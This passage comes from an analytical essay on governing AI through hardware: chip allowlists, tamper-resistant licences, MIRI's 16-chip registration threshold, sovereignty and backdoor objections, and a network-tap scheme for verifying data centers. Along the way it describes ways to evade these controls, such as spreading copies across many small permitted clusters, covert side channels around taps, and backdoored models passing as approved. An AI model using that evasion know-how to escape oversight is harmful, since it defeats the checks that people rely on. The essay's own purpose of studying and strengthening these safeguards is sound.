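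Some protection could come sooner. CNAS proposes starting with firmware that puts a simple operating licence on exported chips. It would then move to chips that show signs of tampering, which are enough where inspectors can visit, and finally to chips that resist tampering without inspections. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* likewise presents Petrie's firmware licence as a quicker option than his more secure off-switches.

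Newer estimates are somewhat shorter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new chips with stronger security, including the time for them to make up most of the world's stock. Scher and colleagues were less optimistic. In late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the CNAS report, and thought it would take two to five more years of development to stop capable states that would cheat only if they expected to get away with it. Upgrading old chips might then take another one to two years, if governments already knew where they were.

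Part of the disagreement is about how long new chips take to outnumber old ones, and recent growth supports the shorter estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling and every new chip complied, compliant chips would provide two-thirds of all capacity after one year and eight-ninths after two.

All these estimates are for secure hardware, such as licences, attestation and enclosures. An allowlist would also need a reliable way to recognise models, and nobody knows how long that would take to develop.

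### The uncovered share and the uncovered amount

Suppose the rule takes effect when the world has 15 million H100-equivalents, none of them with the check. Suppose also that total capacity doubles every year, every new chip complies, and nobody scraps or upgrades an old one. After *t* years, chips without the check make up 1/2ᵗ of total capacity.

| Years after the rule | Total capacity (millions) | Uncovered capacity (millions) | Uncovered share | Uncovered capacity, adjusted for cheaper training (millions) |
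|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 45 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 | 25% | 135 |
| 3 | 120 | 15 | 12.5% | 405 |
| 4 | 240 | 15 | 6.25% | 1,215 |

If the total doubles each year, the uncovered share falls to one sixteenth after four years. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, it would fall below 1%, but all 15 million old chips would still exist.

Scher and colleagues cite research which found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for four years, developers could reach today's level with 1/81 of the computation, and the old chips could do training that would have taken 1,215 million H100-equivalents at the start of that period, as the last column shows. The trend is an average for training and may not last, and the computation needed to run a model falls at its own rate.

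Retirements would do little to offset this. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because AI hardware generally lasts several years and old chips are a small part of a fast-growing stock. If owners scrapped a tenth of the remaining old chips each year, 9.8 million would be left after four years. To cancel out a threefold yearly fall in the computation required, they would have to scrap two-thirds of the remaining chips each year.

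Delay would leave much more capacity uncovered. If capacity doubles each year while engineers develop the check, 18 months of development would leave 42 million H100-equivalents without it, and four years would leave 240 million. In either case, the uncovered share of total capacity would fall to one sixteenth four years after compliant chips went on sale, so a government that tracked only the share would miss the increase in the uncovered amount.

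The example also assumes that every new chip complies. If makers outside the agreement supplied 3% of new capacity, which is about Huawei's recent share, the uncovered amount would rise to 21.75 million after four years. It would continue to rise for as long as those makers kept growing.

### What uncovered hardware can run

The leftover chips matter only if there are dangerous models to run on them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the leading American ones. Since Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, that gap roughly indicates how far open models lag. Ansari cites a similar assessment that Chinese models reach competitive performance within months of the leading American releases.

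How soon people can run such models at home depends on the models' size. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the emergent-misalignment study, takes up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes at the same precision and needs at least seven H100s. People with consumer hardware therefore have to wait until developers can get the abilities of the best open models into a much smaller one. Ansari cites one description of an "efficiency shock", in which new open-weight models reason well with a fraction of the computation that earlier ones needed.

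Training at home is much further off. By Scher and colleagues' figures, one H100 would take 32 years to perform 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than it took to train a near-frontier model in August 2025. If training efficiency tripled every year for four years, one H100 could train an equally able model in about 144 days. A gaming card is slower and has less memory, but Scher and colleagues warn that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and monitoring data centers would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think trying would be undesirable.

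### One copy or thousands

Gomes argues that hardware governance need only "govern the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem". As compliant chips spread, the uncovered fraction shrinks. Supporters can add that the most ambitious uses of AI need fast chips in quantities that only new data centers will have. Scher and colleagues, who aim to prevent superintelligence, reject this reasoning for that purpose because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

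How much the chips outside an allowlist matter depends on how many copies of a model a particular harm requires. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one copy and can wait for the answers. Even at one token per second, that copy would write 86,400 tokens a day, more than most people could read. An allowlist covering 94% of the world's computing capacity would do almost nothing to stop this person if the model fitted on an old server or a gaming computer.

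The allowlist could still stop people who depend on rented hardware. A trillion-weight model is too large for most home computers, and someone without a server would normally rent one from a cloud company. If the large clouds enforced the allowlist, that person would have to buy old chips or find a provider that had them. This would deter casual users more than well-funded groups.

A campaign of automated cyberattacks might need 10,000 copies of a model working at once. A model with a trillion weights performs roughly two operations per weight for each token, or about 2 trillion operations per token. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 15,840 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If they achieved a quarter of that, they could generate about 2,000 tokens per second, enough for 40 copies at 50 tokens per second each. Ten thousand copies would need 250 such groups, or 4,000 H100s. Many large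 models use only some of their weights for each token, and 400 H100s might be enough for a model that used a tenth of them.

Getting that many chips would be a serious obstacle for a criminal group, but they make up only 0.03% of the 15 million already installed. Partial coverage therefore limits large-scale misuse only if someone would notice thousands of old chips changing hands or running together. A rule for new chips would have to come with some way of tracking the old ones.

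### MIRI's threshold of 16 chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues combines tracking with a size limit. It would require any group of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The limit applies to chips that are in one place, in separate machines joined by fast connections, or networked to work together. Smaller groups could stay where they are without monitoring.

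Scher and colleagues give several reasons for setting the limit at 16 chips. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. They also think this is about the lowest limit an authority could enforce. Data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too, but groups of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 16 of them use about 11 kilowatts, far too little to show up in satellite images.

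Their main concern is training. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold and about two years to reach the ban threshold.

| H100-equivalents | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | When the plan would have the group registered |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
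| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

A developer might try to avoid the limit by spreading a training run across many small groups of chips. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections between continents. One of these projects, INTELLECT-1, synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training runs. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8, and they would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

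The limit works less well for an allowlist, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-weight model at 8 bits per weight. Copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data, so the 10,000 copies in the example could run in 250 separate buildings with 16 chips each. Running them as a single network would break the agreement, but an inspector who found one building would see a group of permitted size.

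Scher and colleagues accept this limitation. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them openly released, and say that stopping people from using the open ones is not feasible. Their draft restricts large modifications instead. They add that if someone trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control its use as well as its training.

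Stopping people from running unapproved models would require a much lower limit. The limit would have to be below seven H100s to stop people running a trillion-weight model at 4 bits, and it would have to cover single gaming cards to stop them running Qwen3.8-27B. Groups of chips that small are the hardest to find. A limit of 16 would make little difference to misuse that needs one copy of a model, but it could help against misuse that needs thousands of copies, mostly by making it harder to organise.

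### Registering, moving and buying back old chips

Under the draft, each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of chips, their connections, and serial numbers where available. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The 120-day deadline is optimistic, since the plan's own timetable allows two years to find all the groups of between 16 and 100 chips.

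Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, once inspectors had installed monitoring equipment. Groups of chips totaling fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Most of the world's capacity is in relatively few buildings, so the authority could register most chips quickly, even though registering most of the groups would take much longer.

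Consolidation would also let an allowlist cover chips with no built-in check. The facility could require every job to go through software that compares the model with the list, and inspectors could watch for attempts to bypass it. The check would then depend on the building's security and staff instead of the chip. Disguised models would still be hard to recognise, but operators would have much less freedom to open or modify the hardware.

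To encourage owners to take part, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips outright or let owners keep them in a monitored facility with benefits such as cheaper electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them under supervision, so that nobody could repair them for use elsewhere. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, buying the 4.35 million H100-equivalents that the five largest owners don't hold would cost about $136 billion. The cost might be lower, because used chips lose value and newer ones usually provide more computing for the money.

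A voluntary buy-back would mainly attract people who had no plans to misuse their chips, such as a laboratory replacing its old servers. A group that wanted to run a forbidden model would have a new reason to keep its chips, because they would become more valuable to it as governments bought up others. Scher and colleagues expect some owners to refuse, so they would make reporting mandatory and check it against chipmakers' sales records. They would also use inspections, whistleblowers and undercover operations against illegal sellers.

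Sales records are less useful once chips have been smuggled. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably been smuggled into China. Even the lower number would make 6,250 groups of 16. Finding these chips, installing a check on them or buying them back would require the Chinese authorities' help.

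## Sovereignty and backdoor objections

China's government would have little reason to help put an allowlist on its chips if a foreign authority could use it to shut them down. A country that trusted that authority might still worry about criminals breaking into the mechanism, and its citizens might worry about what their own government would do with it. A remedy for one of these objections can make another worse.

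### Control by a foreign authority

The sovereignty objection is that restricted chips would give another state the power to disrupt a country's hospitals, banks and ministries if they depended on AI. A few companies, mostly American, design the best accelerators. The US government can give those companies legal orders, and an allowlist has to accept updates, so the rules could change after the chips are sold.

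US rules on chips abroad can change after the sale. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. An overseas data center may now need a licence before using its existing chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. An operator can still break that rule and risk punishment, but might be unable to if the chip enforced it.

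The best reply to the sovereignty objection is that buyers already depend on the seller's country, which can cut off new chips, spare parts and security fixes. But those measures work slowly, while an authority that withdrew its approvals could stop all of a country's accelerators within days. If a country had 100,000 accelerators and a tenth of those still working failed each year, about 59,000 would still work after five years without supplies.

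A designer could reduce this power by making approvals permanent, or by letting each government approve models for the chips in its territory. But nobody could withdraw a permanent approval from a model that turned out to be dangerous, and an allowlist written by each government would restrain its citizens but not the government itself.

### A new way to attack the chips

The security objection would hold even if everyone trusted the authority. An allowlist requires every restricted chip to have a component that can block its work. Complex components have flaws, keys leak, and a single flaw could affect millions of chips. An attacker might exploit such a flaw to run forbidden models, or to make chips reject approved models until the chips' owners paid a ransom.

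Supporters can reply that accelerators already carry much of this risk. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's signing key could sign firmware that disables its GPUs, though they would still have to get it onto each machine. A check that only compares a hash with a signed list, and accepts no outside commands, would add little to that risk.

The reply is weaker when the allowlist is stricter. Fast revocation and expiring approvals make the check more effective, but they also give an attacker more ways to stop users' chips.

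### Abuse by a domestic authority

A government could also use an allowlist against its own citizens. The authority decides which models run, and people use models to summarise the news and answer political questions. Officials and established companies may gain from keeping some models out, and outsiders can't easily check a refusal based on secret safety tests. The authority could delay approval of a model from a start-up that competes with a favoured company, or approve a model only after its developer changed how the model describes the ruling party.

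Governments already use rules about computing to favour their own industries. China no longer lets state-funded data centers use foreign AI chips, a rule meant to help its own chipmakers, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). In the United States, the proposed Gain AI Act would have let American companies buy AI chips before China could. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that NVIDIA led the lobbying that kept it out of the 2025 defence bill. Both measures concern chips, but an authority judging models would face pressure from the same interests.

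The best reply is that governments can already ban models by law, and that courts can hold the approving authority to its published standards. A law could require the authority to explain each refusal, and treat a model as approved if the authority missed a deadline. These safeguards would work in a country whose government obeys its courts. Elsewhere, a government could ignore them and still use the chips to block models. A journalist can also disobey an ordinary ban by running the model in private, but could not do so on a chip that blocks it.

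Giving foreign governments a veto over the list would make domestic abuse harder, but it would bring back the sovereignty objection.

### The H20 dispute

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has already alleged that an American chip, NVIDIA's H20, has a remote off-switch. NVIDIA had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The regulator summoned NVIDIA over the chip on July 31, 2025, and, according to Fortune (2025), demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents.

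In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and a claim by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature. Lawmakers had proposed tracking, but their proposals don't show that the H20 contained it. The statement did not describe any test of the chip. Pan Helin, a member of a Chinese industry ministry's expert committee, defended the summons in CTILS's *Experts* (2025), but he too spoke of what would follow "if" the risks were real.

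NVIDIA replied that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. The denial comes from a company with a lot to lose, and outsiders cannot fully check it because much of the firmware is proprietary. Neither the accusation nor the denial has been publicly proven.

A narrower worry, that a firmware update could restrict chips after their sale, has better support. NVIDIA signs the firmware that its recent data-center GPUs run, and Petrie's licensing design relies on a signed update to impose such restrictions. A Chinese buyer could reasonably fear such an update even if the H20 had no backdoor when it shipped.

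In August 2025, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against ever adding such controls. In NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, he notes that hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use the company's GPUs. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". According to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips*, his cautionary example is the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip that gave officials a way to decrypt calls.

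Reber objects to controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. His point about consent applies even to a public allowlist, which users would know about but could not refuse. The Clipper Chip is a less apt comparison, because an allowlist need not let anyone read a user's data.

It is hard to tell how much the accusation affected sales, because US export limits and China's support for its own chipmakers would have reduced them anyway. China banned foreign chips in state-funded data centers a few months after the summons. In August 2026 NVIDIA described its revenue from Chinese data centers as near zero, according to The Standard. Eastland reports that NVIDIA nevertheless earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October, and that it has since stopped selling the H200, the best chip its licences allowed.

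### Chip tracking and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA has been more willing to track chips than to disable them. In December 2025, CNews' *Nvidia будет программно отслеживать местонахождение своих чипов* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that the company had developed software that estimates a chip's location from delays in the chip's communication with NVIDIA's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it.

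NVIDIA removed part of that choice in November 2026. According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026), cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol their chips in the system, called Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners with preferred access to NVIDIA's products. On November 30, NVIDIA said it would require the software from specialist GPU cloud companies outside the United States. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the system covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and that customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips in US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that NVIDIA has not disclosed penalties for companies that don't comply.

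The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification in the chips themselves. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder version 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

The bill's lead sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered similar text in June as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI data-center chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Timed messages to a trusted server would qualify, and so could on-site audits or regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. The amendment does not address which models a chip runs.

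The June text does not apply to chips in the United States. It does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (blocking use outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware, but it does not forbid them either. Commerce must also study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and may require those it finds appropriate.

Some critics think the bill is too mild. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that if audits are merely "periodic", an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can hide smuggled chips. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or with very little notice.

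The House passed its annual defence bill without comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff. The Senate's version included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that leaders of both chambers had agreed to put the Act in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass that bill, so the Act was not yet law.

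Milder controls have therefore won support from lawmakers of both parties and from NVIDIA, the largest chipmaker, though NVIDIA's support came late and under pressure. Eastland recalls that an industry group that included NVIDIA had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, NVIDIA had privately told one of the bill's sponsors that tracking was feasible.

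There is much less evidence that buyers accept tracking. NVIDIA can impose it because cloud companies want its chips, and China's regulator treated even a proposal for tracking as grounds for suspicion. Buyers would have to accept much more with an allowlist than with a tracker, which reveals where a chip is but leaves it working.

### Which remedies address which fears

Fear of control and fear of hidden flaws need different remedies.

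| Remedy | Does it limit control? | Does it find hidden flaws? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control of keys | Yes | No | Several key holders may answer to one government |
| Limits on the rules a chip will accept | Yes | No | A firmware update could remove the limits unless they are in unchangeable code |
| Open designs | Partly, by showing what the authority could do | Yes, in the design | A chip may not match its published design |
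| Inspection of sampled chips | No | Yes, in manufacture | Inspectors cannot see some alterations |

With threshold signing, a rival state among the key holders could help block an order to shut down another country's chips. Limiting the rules a chip accepts would add protection if the key holders conspired. For example, the chip's permanent code might accept only a list of model hashes that applies to all chips equally, and reject any rule that mentions a country or an owner. The key holders could still target a country by withdrawing approval from a model that only its people use.

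Inspection works well only if inspectors recognise a flaw when they see it. Suppose someone has altered 1% of the chips. If inspectors always spot the alteration, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of exposing it. If they spot it in only one altered chip in ten, the chance falls to 26%.

Detection could be even less reliable than that. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, cites researchers who sabotaged a circuit by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. They added no parts and left the layout alone, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A review Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the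 absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

States that are willing to share power can therefore do much to address concerns about control. But none of these remedies deals with hidden flaws in a chip as complex as an accelerator well enough to satisfy a state that expects a capable enemy to have tampered with it.

### Verification without mutually trusted chips

Cankaya's draft describes how rivals such as the United States and China could check each other's data centers under an agreement, which could require operators to deploy only approved models and scaffolding. Cankaya proposes putting the monitoring equipment outside the accelerators, so the two sides wouldn't need a chip they both trust and the equipment could work with existing accelerators. The goal is for it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

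The main device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. Inspectors would divide a data center into units of perhaps a few hundred accelerators and make sure that each unit communicates with the outside only over tapped cables. The check would then work as follows:

1. A user's request enters the unit and the answer leaves it. The tap hashes all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The prover receives them too, and recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
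3. The prover keeps the original data and a manifest that says what each stretch of traffic was.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must put the matching data, with details of the model and software it used, into a sealed auditing system inside its own facility.
5. At least three computers examine the data. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each checks the data against the hashes, reruns the declared computation and looks up the model on the list.
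6. A result leaves the system only if the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier chose.

If an operator answers a request with an unapproved model and declares that model, the computers detect that it isn't on the approved list. If the operator declares an approved model instead, the rerun produces a different answer from the one in the recorded traffic. The operator cannot replace the recording, because the verifier already has its hash.

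Both sides need to inspect only simple parts that do no computing, such as splitters, which copy light from one glass fibre into two. They can examine these under a microscope. The verifier's devices might still hide a message in the timing or colour of the light, so the prover's equipment converts each signal to electricity and back before it leaves the building. Another splitter lets the verifier's device confirm that the conversion did not change the content.

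The trusted computers can also be too small to run a large model. They send the input to a fast, untrusted accelerator without revealing the expected answer, then compare the results themselves. A corrupted accelerator cannot fake a match because it has not seen the expected answer.

The reruns will match exactly only if the operator records everything that affects rounding. Cankaya has used an emulator to reproduce the rounding of Qwen3 4B, a small model, but the emulator is not yet efficient.

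Random sampling keeps the number of checks low. If 3,000 random checks find no violations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most 0.1%, however large the data center is.

The draft's alternative to the auditing system is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. An existing method took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that even at that speed, 100 GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could put an upper limit of 0.028% on the share of violations.

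### What the draft leaves uncertain

Cankaya presents the design as a current best idea and asks experts to find its mistakes. The draft calls its own account of possible attacks under-developed, and leaves several practical questions open:

- Engineers do not know whether they can explain all the traffic leaving a unit by what entered it, since much of that traffic has nothing to do with AI requests.
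- Nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the filter that would remove hidden messages from network traffic.
- It is unclear how to install and power the taps securely, or how a tap could raise an alarm that a hostile state could not suppress.
- A failed check might mean cheating, a software error or a stray cosmic ray. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how to investigate.
- A model with a hidden backdoor could pass as approved, and the draft does not know whether random checks would deter this.

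An operator might also get around the taps by sending data through radio signals or the power supply. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits, so a channel of one kilobit per second could carry nearly 60 tokens per second. That is plenty for one person but far too little to secretly serve thousands of users.

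The draft also depends on guards, cameras and inspections at every site. It suits large data centers under an agreement between states, but could not restrict gaming computers.

### Detection after the fact or refusal by the chip

| | Refusal by the chip | Taps and sampled reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the first forbidden use? | Yes, if the chip recognises the model | No |
| Could a foreign authority shut down the chips? | Yes, unless the design prevents it | No |
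| What must both sides trust? | The check inside each chip | Simple optical parts and the security of the site |
| What if the owner openly stops cooperating? | The check still works until the owner defeats it | The chips keep running without supervision |
| What could a domestic authority misuse? | The list of permitted models | The list, and records of what people asked |

Detection relies on deterrence. Cankaya assumes that a state wants to avoid being caught and will not cheat if the likely penalty outweighs the gain. Suppose a data center answers 10 million requests a day and secretly uses an unapproved model for 1,000 of them. An auditor who checks 3,000 random requests a day has a 26% chance of catching this on any one day and a 95% chance over ten days. That might deter a government planning a secret programme lasting months. But in those ten days the unapproved model would answer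 10,000 requests, and a single set of answers might be enough to help someone build a weapon.

Refusal would be better suited to harms of that kind if it worked, but foreign buyers object to it because it gives someone else the power to stop their chips. Sampled verification largely avoids this sovereignty objection because it gives nobody that power. It also changes the security risk, since an attacker who broke into the taps or the auditing system would be more likely to steal secrets than to shut down the chips.

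The draft's sample rules include a blacklist of forbidden uses, which AI "inspector agents" could enforce by reading users' requests and the model's answers. Keeping those records in the country would offer less protection against abuse at home, because a government that wanted to watch its own citizens would have easy access to them.
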